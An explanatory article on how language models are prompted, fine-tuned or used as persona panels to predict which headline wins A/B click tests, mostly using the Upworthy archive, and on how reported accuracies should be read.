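# Language models as simulated audiences for predicting headline A/B test winners

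## What does it mean to predict the winner of a headline test?

A headline A/B test is an experiment in which a publisher randomly assigns readers to see different headlines for the same story and compares how often readers click each one. Online media adopted the method from technology companies and political campaigns in the early 2010s. More recently, researchers have tried to predict the winner by replacing the readers with a large language model, a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict the next word. They give the model the competing headlines and ask which one people would click most.

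In this research, predicting the winner means picking the headline with the highest recorded click rate from those tested for one story, without seeing any click data. The predictor doesn't have to estimate how many people will click or judge the story's quality. Researchers then count how often the pick matches the recorded result, either pair by pair or over whole tests.

### One test from start to finish

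Hagar and Diakopoulos (2019), in *Optimizing Content with A/B Headline Testing*, interviewed ten media professionals about how these tests run in US newsrooms. A writer or editor drafts several headlines, often between two and five, and loads them into the testing system as variants. When a reader opens a certain page, usually the homepage, the system shows that reader one variant at random. Each showing counts as an impression, and a variant's click-through rate (CTR) is its clicks divided by its impressions. Because assignment is random, the groups of readers should differ only by chance, so a gap in CTR too large to be due to chance must come from the headlines. The test often continues until the gap is statistically significant. Some systems then automatically show the winner to all remaining readers, while others report the results and staff choose the headline.

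A real case comes from Upworthy, a US site that tested its headlines on a very large scale. Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng (2024), in *LOLA*, reprint the record of a test for a story about gas drilling and New York's water:

| Variant | Impressions | Clicks | CTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| "New York's Last Chance To Preserve Its Water Supply" | 2,675 | 15 | 0.56% |
| "How YOU Can Help New York Stay Un-Fracked …" | 2,639 | 19 | 0.72% |
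| "Why Yoko Ono Is The Only Thing Standing Between New York And … Fracking" | 2,734 | 34 | 1.24% |

The Yoko Ono headline won, with more than twice the click rate of the plain one. It got only 15 more clicks than the runner-up, out of about 5,400 impressions for the two combined. If those two headlines were equally attractive, a gap at least that wide would still occur about one time in twenty. Other tests have much wider margins. In another test that Ye and colleagues reprint, one headline got 120 clicks from 4,155 impressions and the other got 41 from 4,080.

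Testing also loses clicks by showing some visitors weaker headlines. In the water-supply test, 5,314 of the 8,048 impressions went to the two weaker headlines. If every visitor had seen the Yoko Ono headline and clicked at its measured rate, the story would have drawn about 100 clicks during the test instead of 68. Ye and colleagues found that tests took up 22.9% of all impressions across the site. They also point out that news typically goes stale within a day or two, so a slow test can finish when few readers are left to see the winner.

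Small publishers have a harder problem, because they may never collect enough clicks. Some of the smaller sites in the study by Hagar and Diakopoulos had given up testing for that reason, and Parse.ly's *Headline testing process*, the documentation for a current commercial tool, lists "not enough data" among the possible test outcomes. Better tools waste less traffic. Chartbeat's *Thompson Sampling Methodology* describes a system that shows each headline in proportion to its current probability of being the best, so a headline with a 20% chance gets 20% of the traffic, and a failing one gets less as the test runs. But the system still needs data from live readers to identify the failing headlines.

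A predictor would need no readers, and it could also judge headlines that no one would have tested. Upworthy's staff wrote far more headlines than they could try out. Nieman Lab, a Harvard-based site that covers journalism, printed all 25 drafts for a single video in 2012, among them "Can You Spot The Celebrity Immigrant?" and "Sarcastic Senator Steals The Show". The choice of headline can also greatly affect how many people read a single story. ProPublica's *Breaking the Black Box* cites an example in which "Thirteen of his family died from Ebola. He lived." raised readership by 1,006 percent over "Life after a plague destroyed his world."

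### The Upworthy archive

Nearly all public research on the question draws on one dataset, the records of headline tests run by Upworthy. The media site was founded in 2012 and had 80 million unique viewers in November 2013, according to *Linguistic effects on news headline success*. After a merger in 2017, its new owner gave the test records to academics. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) documented and published them in *The Upworthy Research Archive*. The archive contains 32,487 tests from 24 January 2013 to 30 April 2015, with 150,817 tested versions, 538,272,878 impressions and 8,182,674 clicks.

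Upworthy tested "packages", each made up of a headline, an image and sometimes a line or two of text. The archive has no images, but it has identifiers that show which packages shared one. A study of headlines can therefore only use comparisons in which the image stayed the same. After filtering out the image tests, Ye and colleagues had 17,681 tests with 77,245 headlines. Half of those tests compared four headlines.

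Across the full archive, a package received an average of 3,569 impressions and 54 clicks, with an average CTR of 1.52%. The median number of impressions was 3,117. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) reports a similar median, 3,178, for a selection of 3,603 paired tests. Headlines that did much better than average were rare. In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, Jung and An (2026) put the impression-weighted median CTR at 1.0% and the 95th percentile at 3.1% in the part of the archive they used to train their models.

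The test participants were an unusual audience. Nieman Lab's *If you’re not feeling it, don’t write it* (2013) reported that the vast majority of Upworthy's traffic came from social media. The tests ran on Upworthy's own pages, so a typical participant had followed a friend's link to one story and then saw the package for another. Staff told Matias and colleagues that the audience could change from day to day. When a piece about a celebrity spread widely, that celebrity's fans might make up most of the participants until it faded. The archive holds only totals per package, so researchers can't use it to check this for individual readers. Some packages also sat at the bottom of the page, where part of the audience never scrolled. The archive counts an impression when the site served the headline to a browser, whether or not anyone read it.

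Editors tested the packages they expected to do best, with no neutral control version, and did not calculate in advance how many readers a test needed. They watched the clicks come in on a dashboard and stopped the test when they felt they had seen enough. Maiorano (2026), in *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?*, notes that this undermines ordinary significance tests, which assume a sample size fixed beforehand. Editors who disliked a result could start a new test with some of the same headlines, and the archive lists it as a separate test. If the data is split carelessly, the same headline can appear in both the training and evaluation sets; Ye and colleagues removed such duplicates. Editors also did not always publish the package with the most clicks. The archive's "winner" column records the editors' choice, so researchers have to use clicks and impressions to work out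 which package readers preferred.

### The randomization fault

In 2023 a scholar told the archive's creators that the variants in some tests had received suspiciously unequal numbers of impressions. Matias (2024) describes the investigation that followed. The imbalances clustered between June 2013 and January 2014, and their size varied with the hour at which a test began. Upworthy's former engineers suggested that the cause was the cache, an outside service that stored copies of pages to handle surges of visitors. The cache had probably saved a page showing one variant and served that copy to everyone until it expired, then done the same with another variant.

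If so, the site showed the variants one at a time, each to whoever was visiting during its slot. Upworthy's audience shifted so much that a headline could win because it was shown at a better hour. The explanation remains a hypothesis because the cache settings no longer exist, but the timing fits it well.

*Author Correction* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the fault may have affected 7,004 tests, or 22% of the archive. It advises anyone studying cause and effect to omit every test from 25 June 2013 through 10 January 2014, which leaves about 25,500. The corrected data have a column that marks the suspect tests. Older copies lack this column, so Maiorano, who used one, had to identify the tests by date. Jung and An also exclude the period by date, as does *TEA-Time* (2026), a study of whether effects measured at one time carry over to another. Ye and colleagues describe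 their data as covering the whole span from January 2013 to April 2015.

Teams that had published causal findings from the archive repeated their analyses without the suspect tests, and Matias reports that none of the findings changed materially. That is reassuring about averages over thousands of tests, such as the effect of negative words. It is less reassuring for prediction, because each prediction is checked against the result of a single test, and that result may be wrong if the test was faulty.

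### Ways to obtain a prediction

The simplest method is to ask a model through a prompt, which is the text a user gives it. A prompted model answers from its existing training, without having been trained on click data. Ye and colleagues told OpenAI's GPT models to act as a digital media expert, labeled each headline in a test with a letter, and asked which was the catchiest. They shuffled the headlines because models sometimes favor whichever comes first. In some runs they added two or five solved examples to the prompt, which does not change the model itself.

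In a persona panel, a model answers as several invented readers. Maiorano wrote ten fixed reader descriptions, loosely based on the US social-media public of Upworthy's time, and had a model play each reader and rate its intention to click on a scale from 0 to 1. Each persona rated every headline three times, and the headline's score was the average of the thirty ratings. For comparison, the same model gave thirty ratings as a generic reader with no description.

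Other methods learn from past tests. One approach uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Ye and colleagues turned each headline into 256 or 3,072 numbers and fitted a formula that predicts CTR from those numbers. The linear version of the formula multiplies each number by a weight learned from past tests and adds up the results. The headline with the highest predicted CTR is the predicted winner. Jung and An instead trained a classifier that takes the difference between two headlines' embeddings and estimates which headline won.

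Fine-tuning goes further and adapts the language model itself, by continuing its training on examples of the task. A model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, run into the billions, so researchers usually take a shortcut named LoRA, for low-rank adaptation. It leaves each original table of parameters *W* as it is and adds a correction, the product of two thin tables *A* and *B*:

*W′ = W + AB*

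Only *A* and *B* change during training. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million numbers, but the version that Ye and colleagues used trains only 32,768 numbers for it. They trained 1.7 million parameters in total of Meta's Llama-3-8B, a model with 7.5 billion, to output a headline's CTR. A click-trained model is one with parameters fitted to recorded impressions and clicks. Jung and An call such a model "grounded" and a prompted model "asked".

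Any of these predictors can also serve as a reward model, which is a model whose scores are used to select another model's output or to train that model. If a language model drafts fifty headlines for a story, a publisher could print the one the predictor scores highest, or use the scores to train the language model to write more headlines that score well. The predictor's score then replaces readers' clicks, and the language model adapts to the score. People also adapt to scores. One newsroom employee told Hagar and Diakopoulos that some reporters deliberately wrote "very clickbaity headlines" to win tests and gain a more prominent place on the site.

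## How should a reported accuracy be read?

Published accuracies for headline prediction range from below 30% to nearly 90%. Some of that variation reflects differences between methods, but much of it comes from how researchers choose and score the test cases. Jung and An scored one model trained on clicks in two ways, using Upworthy tests from the same seven months, and got 87.4% on one measure and 47.0% on the other.

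The 87.4% is pair accuracy, the share of headline pairs in which the model prefers the headline with the higher observed CTR. Random guessing would get 50%. The 47.0% is top-1 accuracy, the share of whole tests in which the headline the model ranked first had the highest observed CTR. Random guessing would get 25% in a test of four headlines and 25.1% across Jung and An's mix of tests, so 47.0% is nearly twice the guessing rate.

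Part of the gap arises because naming the winner of a four-headline test means ranking it above three rivals. If the model got each of those comparisons right 87.4% of the time, independently, it would name the winner in 0.874³, or 67%, of tests. The real figure is 20 points lower because the 87.4% was measured on pairs that are much easier than average.

### Leaving out the close calls

Jung and An counted only pairs with a statistically significant difference in click-through rate, meaning a gap that would arise less than 5% of the time if the two headlines were equally attractive. They then kept only the clearest pair from each test, which left 2,892 of the 38,931 possible pairs. A third of the tests had no significant pair, so they don't affect pair accuracy, but they do count towards top-1 accuracy.

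In the water-supply test from the previous section, such a filter keeps only one of the three headline pairs. The Yoko Ono headline beat the plain one by a significant margin (p = 0.009), so that pair stays. The filter removes the other two because the Yoko Ono headline's lead over the runner-up just misses the cutoff (p = 0.054) and the two weaker headlines are close to a tie (p = 0.496). A predictor can score 100% on the remaining pair even if it can't predict whether the Yoko Ono headline beats the runner-up, which is the comparison that decides the test.

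Most headline pairs in the archive don't differ significantly. In their July 2024 draft of *LOLA*, Ye and colleagues counted 140,655 pairs, of which 39,158, or 28%, did. They trained and tested their models on those alone, arguing that a wrong choice between two nearly equal headlines does a publisher little harm. That is fair, but an editor with two new headlines can't tell in advance whether the gap between them is wide or narrow. An accuracy measured on significant pairs therefore overstates how often the editor will see the prediction come true.

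Difficulty varies even among the significant pairs. Jung and An split their significant pairs into thirds by the size of the click-rate gap. Claude Opus 5.5, a commercial Anthropic model that they only prompted, was right on 67.3% of the narrowest third and 77.5% of the widest. A small model trained on click data scored 79.8% and 87.1% on the same thirds.

### The ceiling set by noise

The researchers grade every prediction against observed click rates, which are partly luck. Suppose one headline has a true CTR of 1.2% and another 1.0%, and each gets 3,100 impressions, about the median in the archive. The expected clicks are 37 and 31. The standard error of the difference between the two observed rates is

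*√(0.012 × 0.988 / 3,100 + 0.010 × 0.990 / 3,100) ≈ 0.265 percentage points*

The true gap of 0.2 points is only about three quarters of the standard error of the observed difference. Under the usual normal approximation, the better headline shows the higher observed CTR about 77% of the time. A predictor that always picked the truly better headline would therefore score about 77% on such pairs.

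A significant result requires an observed gap of about 0.5 points, or 16 clicks. Only about 12% of these pairs would reach it, mostly those in which luck happened to favor the better headline. On that lucky subset the perfect predictor scores 97%. The same calculation for other true rates gives:

| True CTRs | Perfect predictor, all pairs | Pairs reaching significance | Perfect predictor, significant pairs |
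|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1% and 1.0% | 65% | 7% | 86% |
| 1.2% and 1.0% | 77% | 12% | 97% |
| 1.5% and 1.0% | 96% | 43% | over 99% |

Filtering for significance removes pairs that are hard to judge and most of the pairs whose recorded winner is wrong. Removing the wrong labels is a good reason to filter if the aim is to compare methods. It also means that a score of 87% on significant pairs leaves room for improvement, while 70% on unfiltered pairs might already be close to the highest achievable score.

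Top-1 accuracy has a lower ceiling because the best headline has to beat several others, any of which may do better by chance. Suppose a test has four headlines with 3,100 impressions each, one with a true CTR of 1.2% and three with 1.0%. The best headline gets the highest observed CTR in about 58% of such tests. An accuracy of 47% looks much better against that ceiling than against 100%. The ceiling for the whole archive depends on how far apart the true CTRs are, which nobody can observe directly. The archive's randomization fault lowers the ceiling further for any study that keeps the suspect tests.

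The November 2024 version of *LOLA*, by Ye and colleagues, concludes that none of the language-model methods can match the accuracy of an experiment. Under its scoring, the experiment gets 100% automatically because its outcome is the answer key. A fairer comparison would run each test twice and measure how often the first result predicts the second. With true click-through rates of 1.2% and 1.0%, the two runs would pick the same winner only about 65% of the time. Experiments do have an advantage, since more impressions make them more accurate, but the published percentages exaggerate it.

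### Two versions of *LOLA*

The two versions of *LOLA* use the same archive and much the same models, yet their abstracts give opposite impressions. The July draft reports accuracies of around 82–84% for trained models. The November version describes such models as only marginally better than random. Most of the fall comes from a switch from significant pairs to whole tests:

| Method | July 2024, pair accuracy | November 2024, top-1 accuracy |
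|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4, prompted | 57.3–63.6% | 37.9–40.0% |
| OpenAI embeddings with a linear model | 82.5% | 46.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 83.4% | 46.9% |

The training task changed too. In the July draft, the models learned to choose between two headlines, and in the November version they learned to predict each headline's CTR separately. This reversed one of the findings. With a simple linear model, 3,072-dimensional embeddings scored five points higher than 256-dimensional ones in July (82.5% against 77.3%), but three points lower in November (43.1% against 46.3%).

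The guessing rate of 33.0% seems too high. Half of the tests have four headlines and over a third have five or more. Given the full list of test sizes, a random pick should be right about 25% of the time, the same rate Jung and An report for their data.

The test set probably lost some of its headlines when Ye and colleagues removed duplicates of headlines in the training data. A fifth of their 17,681 tests would be about 3,540 tests with 15,450 headlines, but the test set has 3,263 tests with 12,039 headlines. It is missing 8% of the tests but 22% of the headlines, so many tests must have stayed in with fewer options, which makes guessing easier. The average is 3.7 options per test instead of 4.4. In some of those tests, the removed headline may have been the actual winner, in which case the headline counted as correct is only the best of those left.

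A second oddity fits this explanation. The fine-tuned model scored higher on unseen tests (46.9%) than on the tests it was trained on (42.1%), although models usually do better on their training data. Ye and colleagues suspected that their random split had, by chance, put easy tests in the test set. They redrew the split five times with the embedding method, and its test score fell from 46.3% to between 39.8% and 40.9%. With more than 3,000 tests, chance should rarely move a score by more than two points. Missing headlines would explain the difference, provided that the five new splits kept their repeats.

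The November version graded the prompted and trained models on the same 3,263 tests, so their accuracies can be compared. Fine-tuning beat the best GPT-4 prompt by about seven points. Accuracies from different papers can't be compared this way because their guessing rates differ. Ye and colleagues report 46.9%, which is 14 points above the guessing rate, while Jung and An report 47.0%, which is 22 points above.

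### Inconsistent answers and small samples

A prompted model's answer can change when the two headlines swap places, so its accuracy depends on how those pairs are scored. Jung and An gave 2,292 pairs to Claude Sonnet 5.5, another Anthropic model, in both orders, asking which headline got the higher CTR. It chose the same headline both times in 72% of pairs. Its accuracy is 68.0% with half credit for the pairs where it switched, 54.0% with no credit, and 75.0% if they are left out. A model that flipped a coin each time would score 50% under the half-credit rule but 25% under the no-credit rule, because it would have to be right twice. A prompted model can therefore score below 50% without preferring losing headlines.

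Queries to commercial models cost money, so researchers often test them on small samples. In the July draft, GPT-4's lowest score of 57.3% came from 1,000 pairs and has a 95% confidence interval from 54.2% to 60.0%. Jung and An ran several of their prompted methods on 600 pairs, where the interval is about seven points wide. Opus 5.5 scored 70.2% on those 600 and 72.1% on all 2,892. On samples this small, a difference of two or three points between prompts is very weak evidence that one is better.

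### Random splits, dated splits and repeats

Researchers need to evaluate a trained model on A/B tests it hasn't seen, which they can hold back at random or by date. A random split makes prediction easier because the model can learn from tests run in the same week, on the same topics and with the same audience as those held back. A publisher, however, always has to predict the results of future tests.

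In the Upworthy archive, splitting the tests by date instead of at random makes little difference to accuracy. Ye and colleagues trained their embedding method on the earliest 70% of tests and graded it on the latest 20%. It scored 46.25%, against 46.28% with the random split. Jung and An split by date throughout, training on tests from before October 2014 and grading on later ones. They also tried a much longer gap, training on tests from before late June 2013 and grading on tests from 2015. The accuracy of a classifier built on embeddings fell by 3.3 points. But the early period holds far fewer tests, and training the classifier on an equally small sample of recent pairs lowered its accuracy by 1.9 points. The remaining 1.4 points are within the noise. This is decent evidence that the taste of Upworthy's readers didn't change much in two years, even though Facebook moved against clickbait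 in 2014, but it isn't evidence about readers today.

Repeated headlines are the bigger danger with a random split, because a model can score well by remembering how a headline did in another test. In the July draft, about 25% of the headlines Ye and colleagues held out for evaluation also appeared in the training data. Splitting the archive without removing such duplicates will inflate the reported accuracy. Splitting by date limits the problem to stories that Upworthy tested both before and after the cutoff.

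### Could the models already know the results?

Language models are trained on web text, and the Upworthy archive has been public since 2021, so a model's training data might include the click counts. It might also include the winning headlines, which Upworthy usually published and readers shared, while the losing headlines appeared only in the test. A model that remembered either could pick winners without judging the headlines.

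To test whether their 8-billion-parameter model had memorized the headlines, Jung and An gave it the first half of 600 headlines, the winner and the loser from each of 300 pairs, and had it write the rest. It completed one exactly, and it did no better on winners than on losers, even after training on clicks. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* describes a similar check on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, using the first four words of 300 headlines. The researchers scored each completion by its word overlap with the real ending, from 0 for no shared words to 1 for a full match. The average was 0.09, no higher than is typical for text that a model has not memorized, and no completion scored above 0.5.

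These results make word-for-word memory unlikely in the two models tested, but they don't rule out weaker forms. A published headline may be more familiar to a model than an unpublished one even if the model can't complete it, just as a person may recognize a headline they can't recite. Comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to the full text of winners and losers would be a more sensitive check. The completions also don't test for memory of click counts. Jung and An acknowledge that fine-tuning might teach a model to use memories that a completion task doesn't bring out.

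Ye and colleagues tried to test whether OpenAI's embeddings contain the archive's figures. They trained a predictor to tell from the embeddings which of two headlines had received more impressions, and it did no better than chance. That counts against the embeddings containing the figures, but it doesn't test for knowledge of which headlines were later published. They also argue that a model could not have read off the answer, because the archive lists impressions and clicks but not click-through rate. However, headlines in the same test got nearly equal numbers of impressions, so the click counts alone usually reveal the winner.

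The largest commercial models have not been checked for memorization. Jung and An did not run the completion task on Opus 5.5, and their prompt named Upworthy and the years of the tests, which could help a model recall anything it had memorized. Memory of the results would raise a prompted model's score, so it can't explain why prompted models do worse than click-trained ones, but it could make their scores on the archive higher than a publisher would get on new stories. Finding out would require headline tests run after the model's training data ends.

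## How well do language models pick winners when only asked?

In 2024, prompted models did little better than guessing. By November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 picked the more-clicked headline in 72% of pairs with a clear winner. Part of the improvement comes from easier test pairs, and the models' answers still depend on the wording of the question and the order of the headlines.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

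Ye and colleagues asked OpenAI's models to pick the catchiest headline and defined "catchy" in the prompt. A model can be biased toward a label such as "A" as well as toward a position in the list, so they also tried numbers and symbols as labels. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero.

The two or five solved examples in some prompts were the same every time. In half of these conditions Ye and colleagues deliberately marked the wrong headline as the winner. Top-1 accuracy on the 3,263 tests was as follows:

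| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8% | 37.9% |
| Two, correct winners | 34.2% | 40.0% |
| Two, wrong winners | 31.6% | 38.8% |
| Five, correct winners | 31.0% | 39.2% |
| Five, wrong winners | 30.6% | 38.3% |

The reported accuracy of random guessing is 33.0%. GPT-4 beat that by five to seven percentage points, and the newer GPT-4o did no better than GPT-4. GPT-3.5 was no better than guessing. Without examples, its accuracy fell further below 33.0% than chance would explain, so it may have been slightly biased toward weaker headlines, unless the reported guessing rate is wrong.

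Wrong labels in the examples lowered GPT-4's score by about one point, which is within the noise. GPT-4 apparently learned from the examples what kind of answer to give, but nothing about what Upworthy's readers clicked. Five examples were too few to teach it much about those readers.

### Opus, Sonnet, Haiku and Qwen

Jung and An asked Anthropic's models to predict the winning headline rather than choose the catchiest one. They told the models that Upworthy had shown Facebook users different headlines for the same story, and asked which of two headlines got the higher click-through rate. They put ten pairs in each request and told the models not to explain their answers. Opus 5.5 was right on 72.1% of the 2,892 pairs (95% interval 70.5% to 73.8%). On a subset of 600 pairs, it was right on 70.2%, compared with 60.3% for Haiku 5.5, a smaller and cheaper Anthropic model.

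Opus scored higher than GPT-4 did in the July 2024 draft of *LOLA* (57.3–63.6%), partly because Opus had easier questions. Jung and An kept only the clearest pair from each test. But Opus scored 67.3% even on the one-third of its pairs with the narrowest gaps in click-through rate, so the models have probably improved too.

Opus's accuracy rose to 71.5% on the middle third of pairs and 77.5% on the third with the widest gaps. This would be expected if Opus responds to some of the same qualities as readers, since a wide gap means the headlines differed in a way that mattered to many people. Luck could have reversed very few results in the widest third, yet Opus still chose the loser in more than one pair in five. Its accuracy hardly varied with the type of headline, staying between 71.1% and 72.4% on pairs that included a question, a number, a quotation or the first person.

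To save money, Jung and An scored the commercial models only on pairs, so they don't report how often Opus would name the winner of a whole test. Another of their predictors, a simple classifier trained on word counts, allows a rough estimate. It got 69.4% of pairs right and named the winner in 33.7% of tests. If the two measures are related in the same way for Opus, it would name the winner in about 35% of tests, some ten points above guessing, and an editor who let it choose among four headlines would usually not get the best one.

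### The Batman headlines

One of Jung and An's pairs shows what a mistake looks like. Upworthy tested these two headlines for the same story:

| Headline | CTR |
|---|---|
| "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree." | 1.20% |
| "Batman has PTSD but no one is calling him 'crazy'. What gives?" | 0.27% |

The winner's click rate was more than four times the loser's. At a typical 3,100 impressions each, that would be 37 clicks against 8. Opus still predicted that the losing Batman headline would get the higher rate. Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, also chose the Batman headline when asked which one it would click.

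Opus's choice looks reasonable, because the Batman headline names a famous character, makes a surprising claim about him and ends with a question. The other headline leaves out the superhero's name, so readers have to click to find out who it is. That may be why it won, but the test recorded only clicks, not readers' reasons for clicking. Opus didn't explain its choice either, because the prompt didn't allow it to.

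Jung and An chose this example by a fixed rule. It is the shortest pair in which both prompted models were wrong, a click-trained model was right, and only the losing headline had a question mark. It illustrates one kind of error but does not show how common that error is.

### More reasoning and better examples

Jung and An also tried to improve Opus's accuracy. They set it to high reasoning effort, which makes it reason more before answering, and took the majority of five votes on each pair, randomizing the headline order each time. Accuracy on the 600 pairs rose from 70.2% to 73.7%, a gain of 21 pairs, which is small enough that it could be luck. Voting removes errors that vary from one answer to the next, but not errors the model makes every time.

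Examples helped more when Jung and An chose them separately for each test pair. They used embeddings to find the ten pairs, out of 4,928 past ones, whose headlines differed in the most similar way, and put those in the prompt with the winners marked. Sonnet 5.5's accuracy on all 2,892 test pairs rose from 62.8% to 71.2%. Unlike the fixed examples that Ye and colleagues used, these could give the model information about how readers had responded to similar choices. Jung and An didn't repeat the run with the wrong winners marked, so it isn't certain that the model used the results rather than just the headlines.

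The size of the gain is also uncertain, because 62.8% is a low score for Sonnet. In another run, on 2,292 of the same pairs, it averaged 68.0% with no examples. The 62.8% came through Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line tool for programmers, which adds its own instructions to every request. Jung and An removed those instructions for most of the prompts with examples. On the 603 pairs where they kept the instructions, Sonnet scored 69.5%, so the examples did help under the same conditions. But the examples may partly have offset a drop in accuracy caused by the tool. Measured against 68.0%, the gain would be only about three points.

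### Prompts built from hypotheses

A prompt can also include general rules about which headlines win. In *Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) had a model write such rules by showing it a few pairs with the winners marked and asking for hypotheses. One hypothesis was that readers click more on headlines that frame the story in a personal or relatable way.

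The model then used the highest-rated hypotheses to predict further training pairs, and a program updated each hypothesis's rating:

*rᵢ = aᵢ + α √(log t / nᵢ)*

Here *aᵢ* is the share of pairs that hypothesis *i* got right, *nᵢ* is the number of pairs it was tried on, *t* is the number of training steps so far and *α* is a constant. The square-root term is larger for hypotheses with few trials, which keeps the program from dropping new ones too early. Pairs that too many hypotheses get wrong go into a pool. When the pool reaches ten pairs, the model writes new hypotheses to explain them. For new headlines, the simplest version of the method puts the most accurate hypothesis in the prompt.

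Zhou and colleagues tested this on 300 Upworthy pairs, each made up of the most-clicked and least-clicked headline for a story:

| Model | No examples | Three examples | Hypotheses, best setting | Hypotheses, 200 training pairs and the single best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 59.0% | 60.0% | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Mixtral | 55.0% | 55.3% | 60.3% | 57.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 56.0% | 60.0% | 63.7% | 58.7% |

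The "best setting" column gives the highest score among many combinations of settings, which makes its apparent steady gain less reliable. With 300 pairs, each score has a margin of error of more than five points either way, so the highest of many will look good partly by luck. Two of the three models did worse with hypotheses than with three plain examples when the number of training pairs and the way of using the hypotheses were held fixed.

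Zhou and colleagues also calculated that accuracy would average 84.1% if one picked the right hypothesis for each pair after seeing the result. That isn't much evidence for the hypotheses, because at least one of three coin flips would give the right answer 87.5% of the time.

Sengupta, S I and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, add a stricter check in which a second model runs a statistical test on each hypothesis, controlling for other features that might explain the result. They report accuracy 7 to 17 percentage points higher than earlier hypothesis methods, averaged over ten varied tasks, so the gain on headlines may differ.

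### What would you click, and what did people click?

A researcher can ask a model which headline it would click, as if it were a single reader, or ask it to predict which headline got the higher click-through rate among thousands of people. People may say they dislike clickbait and still click it. If a model has learned from what people write about their tastes, its answer as a reader could reflect those stated preferences rather than what people actually click.

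Jung and An put both questions to three models on 2,292 pairs. They asked about every pair in both orders and gave half credit when the model switched headlines:

| Model | Accuracy, "higher CTR?" | Accuracy, "would you click?" | Same headline in both orders, "higher CTR?" | Same headline in both orders, "would you click?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | 68.0% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 72.7% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 61.4% | 51.1% | 66.8% | 56.3% |
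| Qwen3-8B | 56.5% | 51.8% | 53.4% | 26.7% |

Every model did better when it was forecasting. Haiku scored ten points lower when it wasn't, falling from modest skill to almost guessing. This fits the idea that models repeat stated preferences. But Jung and An didn't test people on the same pairs, so they can't say whether human answers would be wrong in the same way.

The two right-hand columns show how much the order of the headlines matters. A model choosing at random would pick the same headline in both orders for half the pairs. Qwen, asked what it would click, did so for only 26.7%. For the other 73.3%, it chose the same position both times. Such answers automatically receive half credit, which accounts for most of Qwen's 51.8% score.

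Researchers who can see the probabilities a model gives to the two answers can partly correct for this. They compare the probabilities and average over both orders, which cancels a constant preference for one position. Scored that way, the same Qwen model reached 59.2% on the forecasting question. With a commercial model, an editor can ask twice. Haiku was right on 67.1% of pairs when it gave the same forecast both times, compared with 61.4% overall, so a consistent answer deserves somewhat more trust.

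Other researchers ask for a number instead of a choice. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* describes a prompt that asks GPT-4o mini to predict each headline's click-through rate for a typical Upworthy-era Facebook user, in hundredths of a percent. Scoring one headline at a time avoids the order problem, but the model then can't compare the alternatives, which may reduce its accuracy. In the simulated shopping tests of *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (2026), three Claude models predicted the results better when they saw both variants together. Those tests used invented shoppers and no headlines, so the advantage may not extend to headline tests.

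### The same model through two routes

The software that sends the question to a model can change the score. When Jung and An sent the same 600 pairs to Haiku 5.5, it scored 60.3% through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models, and 53.2% through Claude Code.

Most of that gap comes from missing answers. Haiku declined 5 of the 60 batches through Claude Code, which left 50 pairs unanswered, and Jung and An counted those as wrong. On the pairs it answered, Haiku was right 58.0% of the time through Claude Code and 60.8% through OpenRouter. A publisher could get the missing answers by asking again.

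Two routes with similar accuracy can also give different answers in many cases. In Jung and An's experiments with news articles and short videos, Sonnet gave the same answer through both routes only 64% to 79% of the time. Its average score is a better guide to how well it predicts than any single answer is to a particular headline.

### How well do people do?

Ye and colleagues ran two surveys of undergraduates at a large public university. Each student chose the more attractive headline in each of 20 Upworthy pairs. Both surveys used the same 3,000 pairs with significant differences in click-through rate. The first also included 500 pairs without a significant difference and let students answer that both headlines were equally good, but Ye and colleagues excluded those pairs and answers when they calculated accuracy.

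The 202 students in the first survey chose the winner 45.2% of the time, and the 339 in the second 51.6% of the time. Students who read the news every day did no better than the rest. GPT-4 did better than the students, scoring between 57% and 64% on pairs from the same pool.

Ye and colleagues report that neither survey differs significantly from 50%, but for the first survey this is hard to reconcile with the number of answers. It collected 3,809, about 3,265 of them on the significant pairs. Even if half of those were "equally good", a score of 45.2% would be almost four standard errors below 50%. The students in the first survey seem to have chosen the losing headlines more often than the winning ones. It's unclear why the second group didn't, though only the second survey included attention checks.

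Both surveys asked students for their own taste and told them there were no right or wrong answers, so neither measured how well people can forecast clicks. The question was much like asking a model what it would click, and Haiku and Qwen were also close to 50% when asked that. The students were a different audience from the Facebook users of 2013 to 2015.

The surveys also collected only one or two answers per pair, so they can't show how well a group would do. If 55% of readers prefer the winning headline, a student who reports their own preference will match the result only 55% of the time, but a poll of a thousand such students would find the winner almost every time. A fairer comparison would ask experienced editors to forecast the results, or ask many readers about each pair.

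### How predictable are headline tests at other publishers?

The Upworthy results may not carry over to ordinary news sites. Hagar, Diakopoulos and DeWilde (2021), in *Anticipating Attention*, used Chartbeat data on 140,918 tests run on the homepages and section pages of 293 sites between 2015 and 2020. They kept only tests with a statistically clear winner and trained a conventional statistical model on the headlines' wording and some context, such as the site. The model picked the winner in 61% of two-headline tests, 47% of three-headline tests and 40% of four-headline tests.

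They also estimated how predictable the results could be from 4,698 cases in which a publisher had tested the same headlines more than once. When there were two headlines, the same one won every time in 74.0% of cases. Some repeats ran on another site owned by the same organization, so changes in the winner reflect different audiences as well as chance.

Hagar and colleagues treat 74.0% as a rough upper limit for predictions from the text alone, but the true limit could be higher. If the better headline wins any single run with probability *q*, two runs agree with probability

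*q² + (1 − q)²*

An agreement of 74% gives *q* ≈ 0.85, so a predictor that always chose the better headline would be right about 85% of the time. That limit falls to 74% only if about half the pairs always have the same winner and the rest are coin flips. Real tests probably lie between these cases, but even in the 74% case, the trained model's 61% missed much of what was predictable.

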